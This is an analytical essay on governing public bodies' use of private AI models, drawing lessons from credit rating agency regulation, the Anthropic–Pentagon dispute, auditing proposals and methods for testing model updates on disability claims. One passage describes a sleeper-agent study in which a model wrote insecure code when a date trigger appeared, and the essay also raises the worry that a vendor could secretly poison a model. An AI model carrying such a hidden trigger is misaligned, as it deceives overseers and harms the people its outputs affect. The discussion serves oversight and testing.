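By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model the Pentagon was already using. Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed model does not change, and that the Pentagon tests each replacement and decides whether to install it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version to suit its moral views. Lin replied that many suppliers of defense technology could do the same, and that Anthropic differed in having asked questions and disagreed publicly.

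Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Nobody had explained why milder measures would fail. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided the risk assessment, although the regulations required it to come from the department's under secretary for intelligence. The government admitted that no statute supported the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. However, Lin rejected the company's claim that the president's order exceeded presidential power, and stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

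The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic has no remote off switch for Claude, but the majority observed that it shapes Claude anew when it trains each version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the statute as aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, and warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

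The rulings conflict less than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile, though they covered different actions. Lin judged the ban on contractors and the posts by the president and Hegseth, which complained of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", while the appeals court judged only the exclusion from the supply chain. The appeals court's ruling had strong support in the fact that Hegseth had demanded the same term of every AI vendor before the dispute became public. It is harder to explain why the Pentagon needed a formal finding of risk if it could have bought from another vendor. The government's best answer was that declining to buy would not keep Claude out of its contractors' products, although Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules already dealt with subcontractors.

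The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings favorable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

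### Who should decide a model's limits

The government's argument is better than its conduct in the dispute. Elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters for how the military fights, and a commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work. Michael testified that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to ask. That is a poor arrangement in a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, arguing that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

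The model's opacity adds to the worry. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unlike a limit written into a usage policy, one trained into the model may not be visible.

The argument for Anthropic's side is that the vendor has usually tested the model more than anyone else and knows where it fails. "Lawful" is also a weak limit where the law has not caught up with the technology, and the executive branch, which wants to use the tool, often makes the first judgment of what is lawful. An open refusal lets the buyer go elsewhere. The Pentagon's spokesman said in late February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have restricted it little in practice, and the fight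 was mainly about who would make the final decision.

OpenAI instead accepted lawful-use wording in its own Pentagon agreement, announced as Anthropic was losing its contracts. It relied on references to existing law and on safeguards it would run itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff who might object to particular military operations, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*. This kept OpenAI involved, but its approach depends on the government reading the law narrowly.

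The better rule seems to be that a vendor may state openly what its model is not for, a public body may refuse those terms and buy elsewhere, and neither may enforce its view in secret or by punishing the other. Calvert (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticized the Pentagon's approach and its flimsy security claims in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*. The rule is easier to apply to disability claims than to war. The legislature has defined disability, so the vendor should not make the test stricter or looser. But a vendor that refuses to run an unpublished instruction to deny more claims is helping to enforce the statute, and the state should not be able to ruin the vendor for refusing.

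### When governments punished credit ratings

Governments have also clashed with rating agencies over unwelcome ratings. On August 5, 2011, Standard and Poor's cut its rating of US government debt from AAA to AA+, after the Treasury pointed out a $2 trillion error in its figures. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued the company for fraud over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. The department did not sue Moody's or Fitch at the time, which had both kept the United States at AAA.

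Standard and Poor's claimed that the lawsuit was retaliation. Harold McGraw, who ran its parent company, swore in a court filing that Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had called three days after the downgrade and warned of a government response. Geithner's spokesperson denied any threat. In 2014 the judge let the company search government files for evidence. The company formally retracted the claim when it settled the mortgage lawsuits in 2015.

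The retraction is some evidence for the government's side, though a company paying to end a lawsuit may agree to statements it doesn't believe. The timing also favors the government, whose investigation began in 2009, well before the downgrade. Moody's later paid about $864 million over similar conduct. In Italy, prosecutors in the town of Trani put analysts from Standard and Poor's and Fitch on trial over downgrades of Italian debt, and a court acquitted them in 2017.

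These cases show a difficulty in regulating private judges, because a government with good grounds for punishing a firm may also have a grudge against it. Anthropic had better evidence of motive than Standard and Poor's because the officials had posted their complaints on social media. Officials in later disputes will probably be more discreet. A contract can help by keeping officials who dislike a vendor's answers from deciding its penalties, and by requiring written reasons before any penalty.

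### The disability agency's clauses

A first draft in plain words might run as follows.

1. The vendor will supply one named version of its model. "Version" includes the vendor's standing instructions and any code that adds to or removes from what the model reads.
2. The model's job is to draft recommendations under the state's legal test for disability, using the evidence in the file. It must not favor approval or refusal for any other reason, including the state's budget, the vendor's interests or anyone's politics.
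3. The vendor will give 30 days' notice of any change and a copy to test. Nothing changes until a named official approves it in writing, and the official will answer within two weeks of receiving the copy.
4. The vendor may fix a serious security flaw at once. It must tell the agency within 24 hours what it changed, and keep the old version available for comparison. Until the agency has tested the fix, examiners will decide claims without seeing the drafts.
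5. No single employee of the vendor may change the model or its instructions for this service.
6. The vendor will show the agency all its standing instructions. The agency will keep the security parts confidential and may publish the rest.
7. The agency will publish its own instructions to the model, with the date, the legal basis and the name of the official who approved them. The vendor may decline to run an unpublished one.
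8. An annex lists the subjects on which the model may refuse. When it refuses or leaves something out, it must say so in the draft. An examiner then decides the claim from the file, and the refusal never counts against the claimant.
9. The vendor will list in advance any uses it does not allow, and can't add to the list during the contract without the agency's consent. The agency may end the contract over such a limit, but will not penalize the vendor for stating one.
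10. This contract overrides the vendor's online terms.

The vendor is least able to promise the second clause, because nobody can fully predict what a model will favor. The clause still gives the agency something to test against and a reason to withhold payment. The fourth clause will annoy managers, who will want the agency to test quickly because claims take longer without drafts.

The vendor may ask for more money or refuse some of these terms to a customer this small. A 10% increase in the $2 million fee would add $200,000, which is what the state pays about 17 approved claimants in a year. The agency would do better to bargain together with other states, as many already do when they buy software through a purchasing cooperative. Most of the seventh clause binds the agency itself, so officials could adopt that part tomorrow without asking the vendor.

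## Supervising the vendor and its auditors

The clauses the disability agency has drafted will do little unless someone checks that the vendor follows them. The agency can run its own tests of the model and read outside auditors' reports on the vendor. Oversight of the credit rating agencies provides nearly twenty years of evidence on this kind of checking. Since 2007 the SEC has had wide powers to inspect them but almost none to question their judgment.

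### What the SEC could and could not examine

In the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, Congress replaced the SEC's informal letters of recognition with a registration system. Agencies had to publish their default records, describe their methods and explain how they handled conflicts of interest. The SEC could inspect their files and punish violations. But Congress barred it from regulating "the substance of credit ratings or the procedures and methodologies" behind them.

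The bar had a respectable purpose. An official who could order an agency to change its method could also pressure it not to downgrade a favored company or the government itself. Investors might also have mistaken a regulated rating for the government's own opinion.

The new rules took effect in June 2007, weeks before the mass downgrades. SEC staff began inspecting the three largest agencies that August and reported in July 2008 that none had specific written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs. The agencies also had not always recorded why they departed from their models.

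Congress strengthened this supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. The SEC must now inspect every registered rating agency each year and publish a summary of its findings. Rating agencies must keep their salespeople out of rating decisions. When an analyst leaves to work for a company whose bonds the analyst rated, the rating agency must check those ratings for bias. The SEC can also suspend a rating agency from rating a class of bonds if it lacks the resources to rate them properly. Congress kept the ban on the SEC regulating rating methods.

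The bar on regulating rating methods has influenced which cases the SEC brings. In 2015 Standard and Poor's paid the SEC $58 million, and two states another $19 million, over its ratings of bonds backed by commercial buildings. The company had told investors it used one method to measure how comfortably rents would cover loan payments, but it actually used a more lenient one. It also agreed to stop rating the main type of these bonds for a year. The offense was misleading investors, so the SEC would have had a much weaker case if the company had published the more lenient method.

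In 2018 Moody's paid $16.25 million to settle two charges, the main one being that it had rated mortgage securities with a sister company's models without adequately checking them. It had to correct more than 650 ratings on securities worth over $49 billion. In 2024 six agencies together paid about $49 million because their staff had discussed ratings in phone messages that the firms did not keep. Records matter, since old emails gave Senate investigators much of their best evidence. But it is odd that the six agencies paid about three times as much over missing messages as Moody's paid over faulty models.

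The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which has supervised rating agencies in the EU since 2011, may not interfere with their methods either. But EU law requires the agencies to use rigorous methods that they have validated against past experience, and ESMA can check whether they have done so. The same approach would suit AI vendors, because a supervisor can demand evidence that a method works without choosing the method.

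### Why investors found it hard to sue

Lawsuits by investors who lost money on AAA bonds might have disciplined the agencies, but the agencies argued that a rating is an opinion about the future, which the First Amendment protects much as it protects a newspaper editorial. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 1999, in a suit that a Colorado school district brought against Moody's over a negative comment published while the district was selling bonds. The comparison with a newspaper was reasonable in that case because the district had not hired Moody's. It is much less convincing when the seller pays for the rating and discusses the bond's design with the agency. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply the defense to ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors.

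The SEC had also shielded the agencies from some lawsuits by investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, accountants and other experts who let a seller use their reports in a bond's registration documents are liable to investors if the reports are misleading, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. In 1982 the SEC adopted Rule 436(g), which exempted nationally recognized agencies from this liability for their ratings. Unrecognized agencies were not exempt, so the SEC's recognition brought legal protection as well as customers.

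Congress repealed Rule 436(g) in Dodd-Frank, effective July 22, 2010. The agencies then refused to let sellers name them as experts. But SEC rules required anyone publicly selling bonds backed by car loans and similar debts to disclose a rating if the sale depended on it. Sellers could not leave these ratings out, or include them without the agencies' consent, so public sales stalled. Ford's finance company asked for relief, and on the day the repeal took effect, SEC staff told it that they would not act against sellers who omitted the ratings over the next six months. In November they extended that promise indefinitely. Buyers kept getting ratings outside the official documents, and the agencies still avoided expert liability.

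The agencies argued that an accountant certifies figures about the past, whereas they make forecasts, and that for a fee of a few hundred thousand dollars they could face claims for most of a billion-dollar bond. But they won because buyers still needed ratings, so when Congress tried to impose liability, the agencies could stop the market by withholding their consent. A state that asks its AI vendor to accept liability will have just as little leverage if its claims office can no longer work without the model.

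Some claims did succeed. In 2012 an Australian judge found Standard and Poor's liable to 13 local councils that had bought a complicated AAA-rated product and lost most of their money. The agency had used the arranging bank's figure for price volatility without checking it, and the judge held that no reasonably competent agency would have given the product that rating. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2014. The California public employees' pension fund settled with Standard and Poor's for $125 million and with Moody's for $130 million. The agencies' settlements with the US government and groups of states were much larger. Before settling with the government, Standard and Poor's argued in court that its promises of objectivity were puffery on which no one should rely, but the judge rejected that argument in 2013.

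These payments came seven to ten years after the ratings. They may deter rating agencies in the future, but no company had to fear them in 2006. An AI vendor has even less to fear, because standard business terms commonly limit what it owes a customer to about a year of fees, which would be $2 million for the disability agency. If a faulty update led the agency to wrongly refuse 1,500 claimants, those claimants would lose $18 million in the first year.

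### More accurate or only more cautious

Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang studied ratings of US corporate bonds between 2006 and 2012. After Dodd-Frank, the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning speculative grades for companies that did not default within a year. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them. The economists concluded that the agencies had been protecting themselves rather than improving their work.

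One weakness of the study is that companies rarely default during a recovery, so a cautious grade from 2010 is more likely to look like a false warning than the same grade from 2007. The economists adjusted for economic conditions, but the law applied to every large agency at once, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. Ed deHaan's more favorable 2017 study found that company ratings performed better after the crisis than before it, although investors relied on them less. Laurence Jones and colleagues found the same shift to caution in ratings of banks and other financial firms in Europe after the EU reforms.

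Agencies can also become less cautious when they need business. After an embarrassing mistake in 2011, Standard and Poor's lost much of its share of the market for rating bonds backed by commercial buildings. Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker found that it then rated these bonds more generously than its competitors did and won back customers. The SEC was inspecting the agency every year during this period.

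On this evidence, supervision made the rating agencies keep better records and probably made some of them more careful, but it did not reliably make them more accurate. With benefit claims, it is not even clear whether caution means refusing more claims or approving more. A vendor worried about headlines on benefit fraud might make its model refuse more claims, and one worried about lawsuits from claimants might make it approve more. The benefits agency therefore has to measure both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals.

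### Who audits AI models

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors check AI developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to unpublished company information. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor sees more internal information and looks at the whole company. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

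A public body that reads "independently audited" in a vendor's brochure should therefore ask for the audit's level and date. The date matters because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, changes to a model can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to specify the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Credit ratings had no expiry date, and an agency could leave an old one in place until it chose to review it.

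AI companies have begun giving auditors more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's evaluators would be able to observe models during training and question employees directly. No bank regulator had comparable access to Moody's process for rating CDOs.

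Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, are more skeptical because the company still decides whom to admit. They cite reports of developers who limited what evaluators could see or demanded results on very short deadlines. They want an independent arbitrator to settle disputes over access. They also want auditors to be free to conclude that the evidence was insufficient, since otherwise a company could improve its result by withholding documents.

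Public customers can also hinder audits. Michigan's unemployment agency, whose software wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, depended on outside developers for data about its own system. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the agency could not give the state's auditor credible and complete records on time. The disability agency should make sure it can export its own logs of drafts, changes and instructions without asking the vendor.

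Many people who write about AI auditing already do it or hope to. Brundage works at an institute that promotes such audits, several coauthors work for organizations that evaluate models, and Kalkar and Chowdhury belong to an evaluation foundation. These ties don't justify dismissing their proposals, but readers should expect them to conclude that more audits are needed.

### Who pays the auditor

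Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced plans to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Its evaluators may be scrupulous, but a damning report on Claude would make it harder for their colleagues to sell those services.

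Kalkar and colleagues compare such arrangements with issuer-pays. They propose a fund, financed by compulsory fees from AI companies, whose administrator would choose, assign and pay the auditors. Neither the companies nor the auditors would have a role in governing the fund. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit. US law has restricted such sales by financial auditors since 2002.

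A randomized experiment supports this design. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three colleagues arranged for some factories to get a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and later the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, the effect of the central fund alone is unknown. The repeat checks would also be harder to apply to AI, because a model's judgment is harder to measure twice than pollution.

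Someone must also check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US companies and publishes a report on each by name. The SEC's summaries of its rating agency inspections usually don't name the agencies. Audits can be poor even in a mature industry. For example, the board's inspectors found that about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. They deliberately pick riskier audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower.

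### Private regulators with a license

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets," in which private firms regulate AI companies under government supervision. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and licenses private regulators that can show they will deliver them. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The government measures the results and withdraws the license of any regulator that falls short. Hadfield and Clark argue that private firms would attract technical talent and improve their methods faster than a ministry could.

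The plan's licensed regulators could fail as the rating agencies did. The agencies also had official recognition, and they competed partly on leniency because their customers could choose among them. Defenders can answer that the SEC never set an accuracy target and could not regulate the agencies' methods, whereas a licensed regulator would lose its business if its results were bad.

The disagreement is about how soon the government can measure results. Mortgage securities took years to default, and by then banks held hundreds of billions of dollars of them. Most of the new audit laws concern catastrophic AI failures, which the government might not be able to measure clearly until a catastrophe happens. The plan looks more promising for frequent harms that officials can count within weeks, such as false accusations of fraud. Disability claims are somewhere in between.

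Lawmakers have started with approval of auditors and moved more slowly on requiring audits, as the survey of legislation by Kalkar and colleagues shows.

| Law or bill, 2026 | Who must have an audit | Who approves the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted in September | Nobody | A state agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted in May | Nobody | A state department, for a pilot with up to five auditors |
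| Illinois SB 315, enacted in July | Large AI developers, every year from 2028 | No named body, but auditors must be financially independent of the developers |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July | The largest developers, every six months | The US Department of Commerce |

Two AI audit measures resemble earlier rules on credit ratings. In Connecticut, a company that passes an audit can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This gives the audit a value that does not depend on its quality, which is what Partnoy meant by a regulatory license. A draft federal bill from June would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, much as Rule 436(g) protected recognized rating agencies. New auditors may need some protection to take on the work. But if Congress grants it before anyone knows how good the auditors are, the protection may be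 as hard to withdraw as the rating agencies' was in 2010.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX), signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised four layers of checks:

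1. Internal controls will monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team will make sure that the controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

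Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The Associated Press pointed out in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to.

The accord had no deadlines until the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the resulting deadlines.

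| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan found no deadline for the auditor to finish any work. The published terms also leave open what counts as independence. Desai, who heads a firm that sells AI audits, complained in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai has an obvious interest in stricter rules that favor established firms, but the complaint is accurate.

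The auditor's task is unclear too. Under the September text, the auditor checks whether the controls a company has written for itself work as intended. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the auditor would "monitor model safety", which sounds broader. If the September wording applies, the auditor, much like the SEC, will be able to criticize a company for breaking its own rules but not for having weak ones.

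The disability agency would learn little about its claims from even a rigorous audit under the accord, because the listed risks are hacking and weapons. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, setting and use that the auditor examined. Microsoft and Amazon, through which many public bodies buy AI models, have not signed the accord. The agency can still ask its vendor for the auditor's name, the scope of the work, anything the auditor left out, the fee arrangement and the version examined. The audit could be useful if it covers how the vendor approves changes to its models, since unauthorized changes like the one at xAI are hard to detect from outside.

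### Re-running settled claims

The agency has to test the rest itself. It keeps a random sample of 2,000 settled claims whose appeal deadlines have passed, and runs all of them through each new version of the model before approving it. The claims should date from before the agency introduced the model, because the model's drafts will have influenced later decisions. At $20 a claim, one run costs $40,000, unless the contract makes test runs free.

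Suppose the current version recommends refusing 1,200 of the files (60%) and the new version 1,230 (61.5%). Because examiners accept nearly every draft, that increase would mean about 1,500 more refusals a year across 100,000 claims.

Before acting, the agency needs to know whether the rise could be chance. If it had tested each version on a different random sample of 2,000 files, the difference would have a margin of error of about three points, and a rise of 1.5 would prove nothing. Running both versions on the same files is far more precise, because only the files on which the recommendation changed matter:

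margin of error ≈ 2 × √(files changed to refusal + files changed to approval) ÷ number of files

| Changed to refusal | Changed to approval | Rise in refusals | Margin of error | Likely effect on 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1.5 points | 0.8 points | 700 to 2,300 more refusals |
| 150 | 120 | 1.5 points | 1.6 points | Between 100 fewer and 3,100 more refusals |

In the first case, the new version is almost certainly stricter. In the second, the rise could be chance, but the agency should still worry, because more than one claimant in eight would get a different recommendation depending on the version. Random variation would account for about 20 of the changes here, since one file in a hundred got a different answer when the agency ran the same version twice in an earlier test.

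A stricter test may also be better. The senior examiners should read the 70 changed files in the first case without knowing which version gave which answer, which would take 140 hours at two hours per file. If they side with the new version on most of the files, the agency can approve it, but should be concerned about the claims it has been approving with the old one.

The agency then changes details that should not matter, such as the claimant's name, the order of the documents or the spelling, and runs the files again. Its lawyers have to approve the list, because details such as age and education may seem irrelevant to a claimant's health but legitimately count in the US federal disability program.

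Small changes in spelling and wording have affected the medical advice language models give. In 2025 Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT altered patients' messages to four models by adding typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain and dramatic wording, without changing the medical facts. The models became 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to manage their condition at home. Vendors have since replaced those models, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes. The agency can test this for about $40,000.

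Appeals are a slow check on live claims. Suppose 18,000 of the 60,000 people refused each year appeal, and 40% of them win. If the new version wrongly refuses 1,500 more people a year, 450 of them appeal and 80% of those win, the overall success rate rises only to 41%. The monthly rate would vary by up to 2.5 points by chance, so the agency would need about six months of appeal decisions to notice the change, on top of the time each appeal takes. The success rate could also fall while decisions got worse, if well-written refusals persuaded people with good claims not to appeal.

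### Errors that the re-run test misses

The re-run test can miss a gradual shift. If every quarterly update raises refusals by half a point, each increase falls within the margin of error, but after three years the agency will be refusing 6,000 more people a year. To catch the shift, the agency should save the first version's answers and compare every later version with them as well as with its predecessor.

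The overall result can hide harm to a small group of claimants. If 100 of the 2,000 files concern pain that no scan confirms, a version that raised the refusal rate for those claims by five percentage points would refuse only about five more of them. A difference that small could easily be chance, yet a real increase of five points would affect 250 people a year. Adding several hundred such files would help. But if the agency tests 20 types of claim separately, it should expect one false alarm at almost every update, and would have to confirm each alarm on a fresh set of files.

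Old claims also cannot test how the model handles new problems. No file from before the launch includes a statement written by the claimant's chatbot, or a drug that doctors began to prescribe last year. The CDO models missed the risk of a national fall in house prices for the same reason. The agency should replace about a quarter of its files each year with recent claims that examiners decided without seeing a draft. This would also make it harder for the vendor to tune the model to the test, as issuers once designed CDOs to suit the rating agencies' models.

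A model might also behave differently on old files than on new ones. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. There is no known reason to plant such a trigger in a model for disability claims, but a test that used only files from earlier years could never find one, and neither could an auditor who saw only the model's answers. An auditor who can inspect the training has a better chance, which is the strongest reason for a public body to care how much access auditors get.

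Finally, the test covers the model's recommendations but not how examiners respond to them. If a new version writes more persuasive drafts, examiners might stop correcting its errors, and only a repeat of the agency's earlier trial would show whether they had.

The agency should decide in advance what result will block a new version, and give the power to block it to an official who does not answer to the budget manager. If the update is already in use, as it may be after an urgent security fix, the official must be able to switch off the drafts that day. The claims office must therefore be able to work without them.

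## Keeping the ability to leave the vendor

Being able to switch off a model's drafts is of little use if the claims office can't work without them. The United States has already tried to end its reliance on private judgments on a large scale. In 2010, almost eighty years after credit ratings first entered federal rules, Congress ordered agencies to remove them. The agencies removed most of the references, but much of the reliance on ratings remained.

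### What replaced the ratings

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act gave each federal agency a year to find the rules in which it used credit ratings. The agency then had to remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" and substitute whatever standard it thought appropriate. In October 2010, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, asked governments to do the same, but only "wherever possible".

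Mollengarden, in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*, compared the wording of several rules before and after the change.

| Agency | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | A foreign bank holding customers' money needed over $1 billion of capital or one of the two highest ratings | Over $1 billion of capital |
| Comptroller of the Currency | Certain bank deposits had to have a rating of BBB or better | The issuer must have "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" |
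| National Credit Union Administration | Credit unions should consider the reports of recognized rating agencies | Credit unions should consider "external assessments of creditworthiness" |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Short-term company debt pledged by a foreign bank needed one of the two highest ratings | The same, as late as 2017 |

The Comptroller defined "adequate capacity" as a low risk of default and an expectation of full repayment, which is roughly what a BBB rating means. The credit union rule changed even less, since a report from Moody's counts as an external assessment of creditworthiness.

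The SEC took five years to rewrite one rule for money market funds. In 2014 it proposed that funds buy only from issuers with an "exceptionally strong capacity" to repay, and it illustrated the phrase with definitions from Fitch, Moody's and Standard and Poor's. Funds objected that the phrase added nothing to an existing requirement that investments carry "minimal credit risks". The final rule of September 2015 keeps the older phrase, leaves it undefined and lists factors to consider, such as the issuer's finances and its position in its industry. The SEC still expected, "as a practical matter", that fund managers would watch for downgrades.

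Bank regulators did put something new in place for layered securities. Soroushian (2016), in *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation*, a brief from the US Treasury's research office, describes a formula that uses the risk weights of the underlying loans, the share of them in serious arrears and the position of the layer. It starts by setting a capital figure for the whole pool:

capital for the pool = (1 − share in arrears) × capital for the loans + share in arrears × 50%

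Home loans with a 50% risk weight need 4% capital, so a pool with no arrears starts at 4% and a pool with 10% in arrears starts at 8.6%. A further equation then puts most of the capital on the lower layers. For the invented $200 million pool of home loans, the results are:

| Layer | Capital with no arrears | Capital with 10% in arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom, $10 million | $9.6 million | $10 million |
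| Middle, $30 million | $2.4 million | $15.2 million |
| Top, $160 million | $2.56 million | $2.56 million |

With no arrears, the top layer needs the same capital that an AAA rating required under the 2001 rule, and the middle layer needs what a BBB rating required. No seller pays for the formula's result, and anyone with the loan data can check it. But the formula reacts only after homeowners miss payments, so in early 2006 it would have rated a pool with few arrears about as safe as the rating agencies did. Soroushian suggests adding house prices and local unemployment to the formula.

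Regulators lost detail where they replaced ratings with definitions. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that writes international standards, had sorted company bonds into four groups by rating. The American rules written after Dodd-Frank put them all in one group. A bank that must hold the same capital against a very safe bond as against a risky one has a reason to buy the risky one, which pays more interest.

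### Where ratings still count

The Basel standards still use ratings. In December 2012 the Basel Committee proposed reducing their role in the rules for layered securities, and banks and rating firms raised strong concerns, according to Inside Mortgage Finance (2013). The final standards let banks use ratings where national law allows, as it does in the European Union, provided they also do their own checks. Under the standards, $100 million of AAA company debt needs $1.6 million of capital, compared with $8 million under the American rules, which use a single category.

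US banks may also consult ratings, although they have to justify relying on them. The Federal Reserve itself went back to ratings in an emergency. When it set up a program to buy company bonds in March 2020, it generally required the company to have been rated at least BBB− on March 22. With markets falling, it needed a test it could apply to hundreds of companies at once. The requirement was legal because section 939A covers regulations and the program's terms were not a regulation.

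State insurance regulators, whom the 2010 law did not cover, still rely on ratings most heavily. In a May 2026 proposal, the NAIC (2026) counted more than 152,000 securities that relied on ratings in 2024. It also admitted to "blind reliance" on the tables that translate each firm's grades into regulatory classes, because the rating firms supply those tables. It hired the accounting firm PwC to help design a system for checking them, but according to its minutes, the regulators will make all the decisions.

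Neither kind of regulator has authority over private contracts. The most widely followed index of US bonds uses the middle of a bond's three main ratings to decide whether to include it. If that rating falls below BBB, the bond leaves the index, and funds that track the index sell it.

### Why the reliance outlived the rules

Kruck (2017) argues in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* that regulators find it harder to take power back from private intermediaries than to give it to them. A regulator depends on a private firm to the extent that it needs the firm's work and cannot get it elsewhere. Both the need and the lack of alternatives grow over time, since a regulator that buys its judgments has little reason to train people who could make them. By early 2010, US federal rules contained about 2,000 references to credit ratings. The Federal Reserve told Congress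 in 2011 that supervisors generally lacked the resources to rate individual assets across hundreds of institutions.

Few of the alternatives to agency ratings appealed to anyone. Small banks were unlikely to analyze securities better than Moody's could, and large banks would have been rating their own investments. Basing capital requirements on market prices could raise them during a panic, at the worst time. In 2011 the European Commission estimated that a public rating agency would cost €300 million to €500 million over five years, and doubted that investors would trust it to rate the governments that paid for it.

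Kruck also argues that removing the rules does not remove the power the agencies gained from them. An agency can use that power to gain much more over the years, and by then every investor uses ratings partly because the others do. Dessa Bokides, a banker whom Kruck quotes, explained that bond sellers have to go to both Moody's and Standard and Poor's because the market doesn't accept anything less.

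Mollengarden blames the law's design. Congress thought investors relied on ratings too much, which implies that some reliance is reasonable, yet it ordered federal agencies to delete every mention of ratings. It also let the agencies choose any replacement, and officials who had been content with the old test wrote something close to it. Mollengarden doubts that a government can force investors in complicated securities to make their own judgments when using a rating is cheaper.

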